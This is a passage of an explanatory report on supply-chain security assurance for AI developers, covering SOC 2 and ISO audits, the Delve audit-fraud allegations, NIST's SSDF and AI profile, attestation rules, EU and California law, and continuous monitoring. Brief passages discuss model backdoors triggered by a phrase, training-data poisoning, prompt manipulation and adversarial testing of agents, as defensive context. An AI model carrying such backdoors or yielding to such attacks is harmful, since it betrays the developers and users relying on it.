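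The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and inspects records, but seldom has time to check every record. Suppose a company tells its auditor that all 2,000 of its laptops refuse packages less than three days old, but 100 don't. If the auditor checks 25 laptops at random, the chance that all 25 pass is about 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The TanStack malware got into OpenAI's source code through two laptops. If only two of the 2,000 laptops lack the setting, the auditor will miss both about 97% of the time.

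When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. A company with a few exceptions can still receive an "unqualified", or clean, opinion if it met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that the company met the criteria except in a stated area, and an adverse opinion means that the failures were serious and widespread. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

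### One control, from policy to evidence

Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners, but doesn't prescribe a method. For example, an AI developer might have 120 vendors and rank 30 of them as high-risk. Its policy might require the security team to review each high-risk vendor before approval and once a year afterwards.

The auditor reads the policy and asks the programme's manager how the reviews work in practice. She then gets the list of high-risk vendors and checks how the developer produced it, because a sample from an incomplete list proves little. She picks ten vendors and asks for each one's latest review, the evidence the reviewer used, the review's date and the approver's name.

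Nine of the files are in order. The tenth review, of a labelling firm, took place four months late because the employee responsible had left. In the report, this might appear as follows:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The security team reviews high-risk vendors every year | Inspected the latest reviews for a sample of 10 of 30 high-risk vendors | Exception: for 1 of 10, the review took place four months late |

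The developer can add a reply, perhaps saying that it has since completed the review and now assigns two people to each vendor. One late review would probably not change the auditor's opinion.

A customer learns from this that the developer does review its vendors and is a little careless about dates, but learns much less about how good the reviews are. If the reviewer glanced at the first page of the labelling firm's own SOC 2 report and wrote "no concerns", the file could still pass. A worthless report from a small vendor can therefore become evidence in an honest audit of a larger one.

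The vendor list is the other weak point. Even if the auditor compares it with payment records, it may omit tools that employees connected themselves, as happened with Context.ai at Vercel.

### How to read a report

A SOC 2 report has four main parts and often a fifth. The anonymous investigation by deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes who should write each one.

| Part | Who writes it | What a customer should look for |
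|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The auditor | Name of the firm, type of opinion, dates, categories |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signature that accepts responsibility for the description |
| System description | The company | The product you're buying, and anything left out |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results | Exceptions, sample sizes, tests that consist only of asking staff |
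| Other information | The company | Replies to exceptions, which the auditor hasn't tested |

The system description is the easiest part of the report to skim, but it is often the most revealing because it shows which products the audit covered. A vendor with five products may have had only one examined, and a developer buying any of the others will learn very little about that product from the report.

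Most descriptions also leave out the vendor's own vendors. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names an outside company, such as a cloud host, and lists the controls that company is supposed to have, but the auditor doesn't test them. Under the rarer "inclusive" method, the auditor tests those controls too. For an AI application that runs on Amazon's computers and sends its questions to a model hosted by Fireworks AI, a carve-out could exclude from testing most of the places where customer data is held. The customer then needs to obtain and review separate reports on Amazon and Fireworks.

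SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer must operate. A vendor might state that customers must delete the accounts of employees who leave, or choose which stored values to protect. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do this, so a developer that does not read the list may be relying on safeguards that nobody has put in place.

A report can also be out of date by the time a customer reads it. Suppose it covers January to June 2026, the auditor signs it in August, and the customer reads it in December. It has nothing on the five months since June. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed, but they write the letter themselves, so the customer is again relying on the vendor's word.

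### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and records its choices in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, several of them about suppliers, and the company has to justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, report to its managers and correct what it finds. An outside certification body then checks that this process exists and works.

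ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company has to consider how its AI systems could affect people, track where the systems' data comes from, and decide how to divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Controls over a described system | Management of information security | Management of AI that the company builds or uses |
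| Who signs | A licensed accountant | A certification body | A certification body |
| What the customer usually gets | A long report with each test and result | A short certificate stating the scope | A short certificate stating the scope |
| How often | Normally every year | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Three-year certificate with yearly checks |

A SOC 2 report has the advantage of showing customers what the auditor did and found. An ISO certificate doesn't show whether the auditor found 20 minor problems or none. It can still be useful, because the company has to keep the process running for three years and a customer can ask for the Statement of Applicability to see which controls the company left out. Neither ISO standard certifies a product, so a company can hold ISO 42001 certification and still release a model with a hidden backdoor, provided it followed a reasonable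 process and didn't find the backdoor.

### What the AI developers' own certificates cover

The large AI developers are vendors too, and they advertise these audits to their customers.

| Developer | What it lists publicly | Products concerned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | The API and the business versions of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | The Claude API and business plans |
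| Google | SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Google Cloud and Workspace, including Gemini services sold through them |

The full SOC 2 reports are confidential, and customers normally have to sign an agreement to read one, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each examined system includes. The public lists are organised around products that businesses buy, and a customer shouldn't assume that the lists also cover the clusters where a developer trains its next model or the tools its researchers use.

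This boundary is reasonable for SOC 2, which Pawlicki describes as meant to show customers that a service company protects their information. A bank wants to know who can read its chats and has less reason to care whether a rival could steal the weights of an unreleased model. But someone could read a clean SOC 2 report without learning how well a developer guards those weights.

The live product and research systems also overlap in practice. A released model's weights sit on the machines that serve customers, so access controls on those machines may protect the weights too. An engineer's laptop may hold credentials for both the product and a research project. ISO 42001 comes closer to covering training, because it deals with how a company develops AI. Its auditors check whether the company manages its risks, but they don't try to break into the training cluster.

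### New criteria for AI

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with guidance that the AICPA revised in 2022. On 28 October 2026 it published a draft replacement, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others. It also contains new "points of focus", which are notes on what a good control might address. As Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the AI points cover:

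- governance of AI and monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which somebody words an input so as to make a model misbehave
- poisoned data and the management of training data
- telling people when AI produced an output
- risks from automated decisions

The AICPA will take comments on its draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Since a Type 2 examination covers months of operation, customers may not see many of the reports that must use the new criteria until well into 2028.

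Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, which covers the current version, explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, as long as they meet the criterion itself in all material respects. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a company could get a clean opinion without a separate control for data poisoning.

A company that does address this might write a control such as "a second engineer approves every new training dataset, and the pipeline checks its hash". An auditor could sample 20 datasets and look for the approvals. That would make it harder for somebody to add a dataset unnoticed, but it wouldn't find a poisoned dataset that two engineers had approved in good faith.

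In August, the assessment firm Tevora listed software supply-chain security among the subjects that new criteria might emphasise, but warned companies not to act on guesses. Umesh's summary of the draft doesn't mention the subject. It would be a pity if the final version left it out, given how many of the year's incidents began with a software package.

KPMG expects the update to produce criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and for SOC 3, a short version of the report that a company may publish. In November, the AICPA followed with a second draft, on how a company must describe its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The second draft could matter as much as the first, because customers wouldn't have to guess whether a report covers an AI company's training systems if the rules made the company say so plainly.

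### Certifying agents

SOC 2 and ISO audits don't test how an AI agent behaves when someone tries to trick it. In October the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. Their new review combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). They are still piloting it, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

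CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that AIUC-1 involves thousands of hostile test scenarios based on real incidents, with tests of the AI agent's behaviour at least every quarter. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit work, also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 42001 certification. Quarterly tests suit agents better than a yearly audit because a new model or a changed instruction can suddenly alter an agent's behaviour.

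The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to ask for results from the latest quarterly test. Zeltser also notes that a vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. Buyers should therefore find out which controls were tested by attacking the agent and which were met with a written policy.

### The allegations against Delve

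All these schemes depend on the auditor actually doing the work. Software companies have sped up that work with governance, risk and compliance (GRC) platforms, which connect to a company's systems, collect evidence and organise it for the auditor. Delve, one of these companies, was founded in 2023 and promised to be the fastest. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. One customer, writing anonymously as deepdelver, investigated with people at other affected companies and published the results in March 2026. Deepdelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them with little or no checking.

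Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. In 493 of them, the part where each company is supposed to describe its own system contained the same awkward sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution". This is less damning than it looks, because small companies that use the same platform may adopt the same policies without changing the wording, and a shared template doesn't show whether the safeguards exist.

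The test results are much harder to explain. Auditors can test some controls only if a certain event happens. For example, they can't check whether a company deletes a departing customer's data if no customer leaves. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that no security incident had been reported, no important changes had occurred in key roles, and no customer had left.

If 99% of young companies would get through three months without an important change in key roles, which is a generous assumption, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. At a more realistic 90%, it is about one in 700 billion. Every report also stated that the auditor couldn't test cybersecurity insurance because there had been no incidents, which is irrelevant, since an auditor can check that a company is insured by asking to see the policy.

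Some of the drafts already contained the tests, the results and a clean conclusion, even though the customer had not yet supplied a description of their company. An auditor's opinion was worthless if they signed such a draft unchanged, but if they did the tests and then corrected the draft, Delve had only supplied a very badly designed template.

Delve's chief executive told customers in December that the email's claims were false, that their audit reports were valid and that the exposed document had linked to "draft audit reports". The company also said that no two reports were the same. These statements predate deepdelver's article, so they don't address its counts. The best point in Delve's favour is still that the reports were described as drafts, since comparing them with the final signed reports would show how much the auditors changed. Deepdelver says that the audit firms approved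 the template unchanged.

Other allegations depend more on deepdelver's own experience, which other customers reportedly shared. One is that customers received ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Another is that a public page listed security measures before the customer had set up any. Deepdelver is anonymous and has a grievance, so the allegations deserve some caution. But anyone can repeat the counts using the leaked files deepdelver posted, and deepdelver also admits that their own company signed policies it knew to be inaccurate.

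Delve's low price should have been a warning. According to deepdelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. Deepdelver says the client received an automated scan instead of the test.

### How the accountants responded

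Auditors had expected something like this before deepdelver's article appeared. In February, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described platforms that promised results within weeks or even hours and passed customers on to small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a source would be the same apart from the logo.

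These auditors compete with the cheap firms, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The platforms reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Both can be right. Pulling a list of user accounts directly from a company's systems is better than asking for screenshots, and the auditors quoted in the article welcome it. The platform's role becomes a problem when it also influences which tests the auditor runs and the auditor's deadline.

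The AICPA addressed that relationship in April. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants against contracts that let a platform control the scope, timing or evidence of an examination, or that make the accountant financially dependent on it. According to the summary of the guidance in Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), a report has value only if the auditor's decisions stay independent of the commercial relationship. This seems sound, although Plante Moran sells audits and so has an interest in the argument.

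The AICPA's main tool is peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. Until recently, a reviewer might look at a single SOC 2 file, which can't reveal copying. Under guidance issued in May, which doesn't name Delve, reviewers who see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines should pull several files, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, samples and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming". From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers before they inspected firms that do SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

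Comparing five files would probably have exposed reports like the leaked ones. But a firm with nonconforming work may only have to improve its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed engagements, and neither step guarantees that customers holding the bad reports will hear about the problems.

Peer review also covers only the firms that take part in it. Pawlicki says accountants who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled in peer review, or without a licence, are breaking state law. Those cases fall to the state boards that license accountants. Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum says people should also tell these boards about firms that ignore the standards.

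Customers can do some of this checking themselves. A large AI developer may hold SOC 2 reports from a hundred vendors, a better collection than most peer reviewers see. It could group them by auditor and search for identical passages. Auditors normally reuse the wording of their tests, but identical results across vendors for things that depend on events, such as staff changes, would justify calling the auditor. The developer can also look up the auditor's licence and latest peer review, which takes a few minutes and needs no technical knowledge.

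Few customers seem to look that closely. Deepdelver found that quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the author's company lost several sales because it couldn't answer honestly. Follow-up questions helped those customers even though the report contained no useful information.

### LiteLLM's audits

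LiteLLM, whose poisoned releases reached Mercor in March 2026, had been a Delve customer. It later announced that it was working with Vanta, another GRC platform, to recertify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. It has since made a new Type 2 report available, according to its post *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. In October, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM.

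The March attack came through an unpinned security scanner that could read publishing credentials. No SOC 2 criterion specifically requires a company to pin its tools. A careful auditor might have asked why the scanner could read those credentials, but another careful auditor might have sampled 25 code changes, found an approval for each and looked no further. The case doesn't show that a fake audit let the first attack happen, or that a genuine audit was useless against the second.

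For October, much depends on the period the new report covers. A report on a period that ended before 27 May, when LiteLLM leaked the key that the attacker later used, would not cover the leak. A report on the summer would include the failure to revoke the key, and an auditor who examined that incident could have asked for proof that each leaked key no longer worked. But if the company had ten incidents in the period and the auditor examined three at random, the sample would have only a 30% chance of including this one.

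The final approval would have been even harder to question. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, so anyone who later sampled the release might have found the two approvals that the control required at the time.

Customers also learn less from the move to Vanta than it might seem, because Vanta supplies only the platform, and an accountant still has to do the tests and sign the opinion. A LiteLLM customer should find the accountant's name on the first page of the new report, check the period it covers, and ask what has changed since then.

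### Do audited companies have fewer break-ins?

There seems to be no good study of whether SOC 2 audits reduce break-ins, and one would be difficult to do. Practically every technology company that sells to large businesses is expected to have a SOC 2 report, so there are few similar companies without one to compare. Companies also tend to get their first report when they begin to win big customers and become more attractive to thieves. A simple count might therefore show that audited companies suffer more break-ins, even if the audits help.

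A better study would compare companies that all have reports, to see whether those with exceptions in their access controls have more break-ins over the following year than those with none. The reports are confidential, but a cloud company or an insurer with thousands of them could run this study. If exceptions didn't predict break-ins, customers could stop spending time on them.

Until somebody does this, the best evidence is what an auditor would plausibly have seen before a particular incident:

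| Incident | What an auditor might have tested | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Whether staff used sign-in methods that resist fake pages | Possibly, but OpenAI would still have sent names and email addresses |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Whether the company had reviewed each vendor on its list | Probably not, because Context.ai wasn't a supplier |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | Whether laptops had the new package settings | Only if the sample happened to include an unprotected one |
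| Uber's data at Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Whether the vendor removed access that staff no longer needed | Perhaps, if the stolen credentials were among those it should have removed |

These guesses make SOC 2 look weak, but they cover only incidents, which are by definition cases where the controls failed. They leave out attacks that SOC 2 prevented, such as when a vendor deletes old accounts before an audit and a thief can no longer use them. Preparing for the first audit may do more good than the report itself, because a small company often has no list of its vendors or of who can access its live systems until an auditor asks for one.

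Pawlicki says that most service companies hire competent auditors and that most reports are sound, which is probably true. A customer that stopped accepting SOC 2 reports because of Delve would be left with questionnaires, which are easier to fake. A sensible developer would accept a good Type 2 report as proof that a vendor's routine controls work, and use the time saved to ask about what the report doesn't cover. It might ask a labelling firm to show the settings on three workers' laptops. It might ask a software vendor who can publish a release outside working hours, and whether anyone would be alerted then if the release rules changed.

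## Secure development frameworks and legal duties

A SOC 2 auditor tests controls that the company chose itself. Governments have also tried to specify which controls a software company should have, and AI developers have published their own promises. A customer needs to know which kind of document it is relying on. A list of recommended practices is only advice, and a promise depends on someone holding the company to it. A law carries penalties, though it may let the company judge its own compliance. Few of the documents below require an outsider to check the company's records.

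### Four groups of practices

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a list of practices from NIST, the American standards institute. The practices fall into four groups, and each practice contains one or more tasks. Here is how one task from each group might apply to a company about to publish the weights of a new coding model.

| Group | Task | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
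| Prepare the organisation | Separate and protect each development environment | Keep the machines that test the model from changing the files that the release pipeline will publish |
| Protect the software | Archive the files and supporting data for each release | Store a read-only copy of the weights, tokenizer and settings, with their hashes and a list of the training datasets |
| Produce well-secured software | Verify that third-party components meet the company's requirements | Check the signature on the tool that converts the weights to Safetensors |
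| Respond to vulnerabilities | Gather reports of possible flaws and investigate the credible ones | Give outsiders an address for reports, and test a claim that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code |

The tasks in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* describe results and leave the method open. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets companies of any size use the list with any technology. It also makes the list vague, because each company decides for itself what "well-secured" means. The tasks come in no order of importance, so a small AI company gets little help deciding what to do first.

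The examples under each task are more specific, and some fit the attacks of 2026 well. Checking the integrity of every tool in the build pipeline might have caught the tampered copy of Trivy. Auditing all use of powerful accounts might have exposed the intruder who spent eleven days inside LiteLLM's systems. By monitoring the settings on engineers' laptops, OpenAI could have found which ones had no waiting period when the TanStack malware arrived. But the examples are optional, so a company can claim to follow the SSDF without doing any of them.

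### The profile for AI models

NIST wrote the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) for ordinary software, so it has no tasks for training data or model weights. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a companion document for AI, and NIST published it as SP 800-218A in July 2024. It is meant for companies that make models, companies that build products on them, and customers who buy those products. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the document.

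*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues) adds tasks for protecting weights and training data from theft and tampering. For weights, the suggested measures include encryption, hashes, signatures, approval by more than one person and machines with no outside connection. The profile also adds a practice on data integrity, under which a developer should check a dataset for signs of poisoning or tampering before training on it, record where the data came from, and note any data of unknown origin.

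The task on origins is realistic, because few developers could trace everything in a large collection of web pages. They could still use a written list of the untraceable parts to decide where to look first if a model misbehaved. The task on poisoning is much harder to satisfy, because a developer could inspect its data carefully, follow the profile in full and still train a backdoored model.

The profile covers the development of models but not their deployment or operation, so it offers little guidance on cases like Mythos, where outsiders reached a finished model through a vendor's access.

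### Is version 1.2 final?

In June 2025 President Trump ordered NIST to update the SSDF, with particular attention to how companies deliver software. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December and, according to its slides, planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026. But the project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1 as final when NIST updated the page on 13 April. Contracts that include the SSDF should therefore name the version.

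The draft adds a practice on continuous improvement and another on updates. The second has four tasks:

- Test every release thoroughly, in conditions like those of real customers.
- Release updates in stages, with time for customers to report problems.
- Let customers return to an earlier version, but stop attackers from forcing a return to one with known flaws.
- Keep the system that delivers updates reliable.

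The draft also recommends letting customers control when they update, if possible. A waiting period gives them this control even when the supplier doesn't offer it.

If an AI developer has a coding tool on 100,000 laptops and sends each update to 1% of them a day before the rest, malware noticed during that day reaches 1,000 laptops instead of 100,000. Cursor's marketplace served a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours in October, so a one-day wait would have protected most users.

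A staged release works only if an intruder can't skip the first stage. The attacker who switched off LiteLLM's release rules in October could probably have switched off a staged release too, so the delay is safer in a separate system that the release pipeline can't change. Urgent security fixes also need a faster route, as they do with waiting periods.

### From executive order to signed form

The American government tried to make this list of practices a condition of selling to federal agencies. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). It required NIST to identify good practices and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to make agencies comply with them.

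OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022) required agencies to get a self-attestation, a signed statement that the supplier follows secure development practices, before using a supplier's software. Self-attestation was enough by default, but agencies could require an outside assessment for critical software. The cybersecurity agency CISA released the standard attestation form in March 2024, eighteen months after OMB's memorandum.

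CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) require a signature from the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently does four things:

- It builds software in separate, monitored environments, with more than a password at sign-in and encryption for credentials.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its own code and outside components secure.
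- It records where its code and components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checks for flaws before each release and accepts reports from outsiders.

A supplier could instead attach an assessment by an approved outside firm, in which case nobody had to sign. A supplier that couldn't attest to everything had to list the gaps, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan. The agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or a waiver.

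President Biden's January 2025 order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence supporting their attestations and required CISA to test a sample of those attestations. President Trump removed these requirements in June through *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025).

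OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), also known as M-26-05, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 by rescinding the 2022 memorandum and its 2023 update. In July, the White House list of memoranda still included M-26-05 and showed no later memorandum on the subject.

### For and against self-attestation

A supplier that knowingly lied on the signed form could be prosecuted for making a false statement to the government, which should deter companies tempted to answer yes to everything, as Security Magazine's *The CISA releases a secure software development attestation form* points out. Having to sign also gives an executive a reason to ask the engineers whether the statement is true. A supplier could give the same form to every agency.

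OMB argued that the attestation process was "unproven and burdensome" and "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also objected that the form did not cover insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs. The law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) adds that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors.

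The form's burden is easy to exaggerate. CISA estimated that each response would take three hours and 20 minutes. Making the statement true across all of a company's products takes far more work, but much of that is security work the form was supposed to encourage. OMB has a stronger case for calling the form unproven, since nobody seems to have compared break-ins at suppliers that signed it with break-ins at suppliers that didn't. But OMB's memorandum gives no evidence that separate rules for each agency work better.

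The form's wording is a more serious weakness, because an executive who signs to the best of their knowledge commits no crime by being badly informed. The form also does not cover third-party components built into a product, beyond the supplier's general promise to manage the risks from those components. Most of the package attacks in 2026 came through such components.

The two attacks on LiteLLM help show what a form like this can do. Before March, an executive who understood how LiteLLM's pipeline exposed its publishing credentials couldn't honestly have signed the first statement, and might have had the pipeline fixed. By October, after the repairs, an executive who didn't know that a leaked key still worked could have signed in good faith. An agency that downloaded the free version would not have received a form, because the rules exempted free public software.

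Self-attestation can make a supplier notice a weakness it already has the means to see, but it does little about other weaknesses. Supporting evidence would make it more useful. For riskier purchases, NIST recommends collecting records of specific controls and monitoring whether suppliers keep to what they attested. An AI developer could likewise ask its own software vendors for the attestation form and, for example, a list of every account that can change the vendor's release rules.

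### What American agencies can still ask for

Federal agencies remain responsible for the software on their networks. They must keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and write policies that match their own risks. They may still use the old form and may require a supplier to provide an SBOM on request. For a cloud service, OMB advises them to ask for an SBOM of the live system.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the rescission as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. An agency that runs a model on classified documents can now ask harder questions than one that uses a chatbot to draft press releases. The drawback is that an AI developer may have to answer a different set of questions for each agency.

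### Rules that bind AI developers now

Europe and California have introduced duties that apply whether or not the developer sells to a government. Of the laws that impose these duties, only the Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about software security.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Law | Promise that helps a developer show it complies with the EU's AI Act | Law that enforces a developer's own promises |
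| Who is covered | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Signatories with the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What they must do | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; later, check third-party components and fix flaws | Set a security goal, protect unreleased weights and report serious breaches | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; report critical safety incidents |
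| Who checks | National authorities, though makers of most products assess themselves first | The European Commission's AI Office | California's attorney general |
| Status | Reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most others from 11 December 2027 | Published in July 2025; the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as a desktop chat application or a coding tool that runs on the user's computer. A model that people use only through a website mostly falls outside it. Makers of covered products must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has occurred, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems.

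The October attack on LiteLLM shows how tight these deadlines are. LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. The Act may treat the company as the maker of its free package, depending partly on how the company earns money from it. If so, the first warning was due by about 13:00 the next day, the fuller report by 24 October and a final report a month later. Had the duty been in force in March, it might also have applied to OpenAI's Axios incident, because that attack put a signing certificate at risk. OpenAI announced that incident ten days after it happened.

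Reports help the authorities warn other companies, but they come after the damage. The duty to examine outside components before using them could prevent some attacks, but it doesn't start until December 2027. The Open Source Security Foundation is already preparing for it, and presents its Gemara project as a way to simplify attestations and help companies meet the duty (OpenSSF, 2026). Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so European self-assessment is backed by stronger penalties than the American form was.

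The AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and the code of practice explains how developers can show that they meet this requirement. A signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop and chooses measures to match. These include controlling access to unreleased weights, guarding against theft by employees, and testing the defences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused but is still subject to the AI Act, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

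The code and SB 53 have different reporting rules for the theft of weights. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days. SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and then normally allows 15 days to report it. A developer could therefore have to report a theft to EU authorities but not to California.

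SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this requirement is broader than specific security controls, such as blocking new software packages on company laptops. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but must first learn of it, and the law's whistleblower protections may do more to reveal violations than the documents developers publish.

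### What the developers promise

The large developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, and their security commitments focus on model weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gave developers a common scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
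| SL1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

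Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The scale is useful because it makes a developer specify which attackers it expects to stop. But it was designed to protect model weights, so a company could secure its weights to SL3 and still lose source code through a compromised software package on an engineer's laptop. RAND's 2026 report on training methods covers more of these other risks.

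Anthropic made a more detailed promise about suppliers in its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025. For its more capable models, it promised to secure the systems and software used in development "to ensure only trusted code and hardware is used". It expected to need a software inventory and file integrity checks, and it named the SSDF and SOC 2 among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. It also promised to document how models would stay protected in a partner's environment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this wording shouldn't be read as its current commitment.

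Even the 2025 wording would not clearly have covered the Mythos incident. The standard was meant to stop attackers from stealing weights, and the outsiders reportedly used the model without taking its weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists vetting suppliers and software libraries, and independent security audits, as examples of possible controls, so this part is closer to a list of practices than a commitment. OpenAI's supplier terms are much more specific, but they bind the suppliers and not OpenAI.

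Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law. This may make developers more cautious about what they publish. A company that promises a three-day waiting period on every engineer's laptop breaks its promise if it misses one, so it may prefer to promise only "appropriate" supplier security, which it can hardly fail to provide. The attorney general could enforce the specific promise far more easily, and a customer could check it. Customers who want specific promises will probably have to write them into their own contracts, with a date and a right to see the results.

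## Checking controls between audits

A company that promises a three-day waiting period on every engineer's laptop needs to know whether every laptop has one today. An auditor who comes once a year and samples 25 laptops can't confirm that, so many companies run automated checks between audits, which security teams call continuous monitoring.

The accounting firm EY argues in *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* that slow cycles no longer work, because AI systems can combine several minor flaws into a complete break-in within minutes or hours. It wants companies to work towards patching critical flaws in days, and to prove that they do so on old and forgotten systems too. EY earns money from this kind of work, but the package attacks of 2026 support its point about speed.

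### One rule from start to finish

To monitor a control between audits, someone first writes it as a rule that a program can test. The program repeatedly collects evidence from laptops, cloud accounts and code repositories, compares it with the rule, and alerts a named person when something fails. That person fixes the problem, the program runs the test again, and the system records the dates of the fix and the retest.

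"We secure our build pipelines" is too vague to test. A testable rule is that every workflow must refer to outside actions by commit hash. (Actions are GitHub's name for the ready-made steps that pipelines borrow from other projects.) The program would treat these two lines differently:

```
uses: example-org/scan@v2      # fails: the label can move
uses: example-org/scan@5d1c0e7a9b3f42684ce1a0d97b85f3e26c4471ab      # passes
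```

| Part of the loop | What it involves here |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The workflow files on every branch of every repository, fetched each hour |
| Test | Find each `uses:` line, skip actions stored in the same repository, and fail any other line that doesn't end in `@` and a 40-character hash |
| Alert | A message to the repository's owner that quotes the line |
| Fix | Replace the label with the hash of a version that somebody has checked |
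| Record | The repository, the line, who fixed it, and when it failed and passed |

The program has to read every branch because the attackers who published Red Hat's compromised packages in June never touched the main one.

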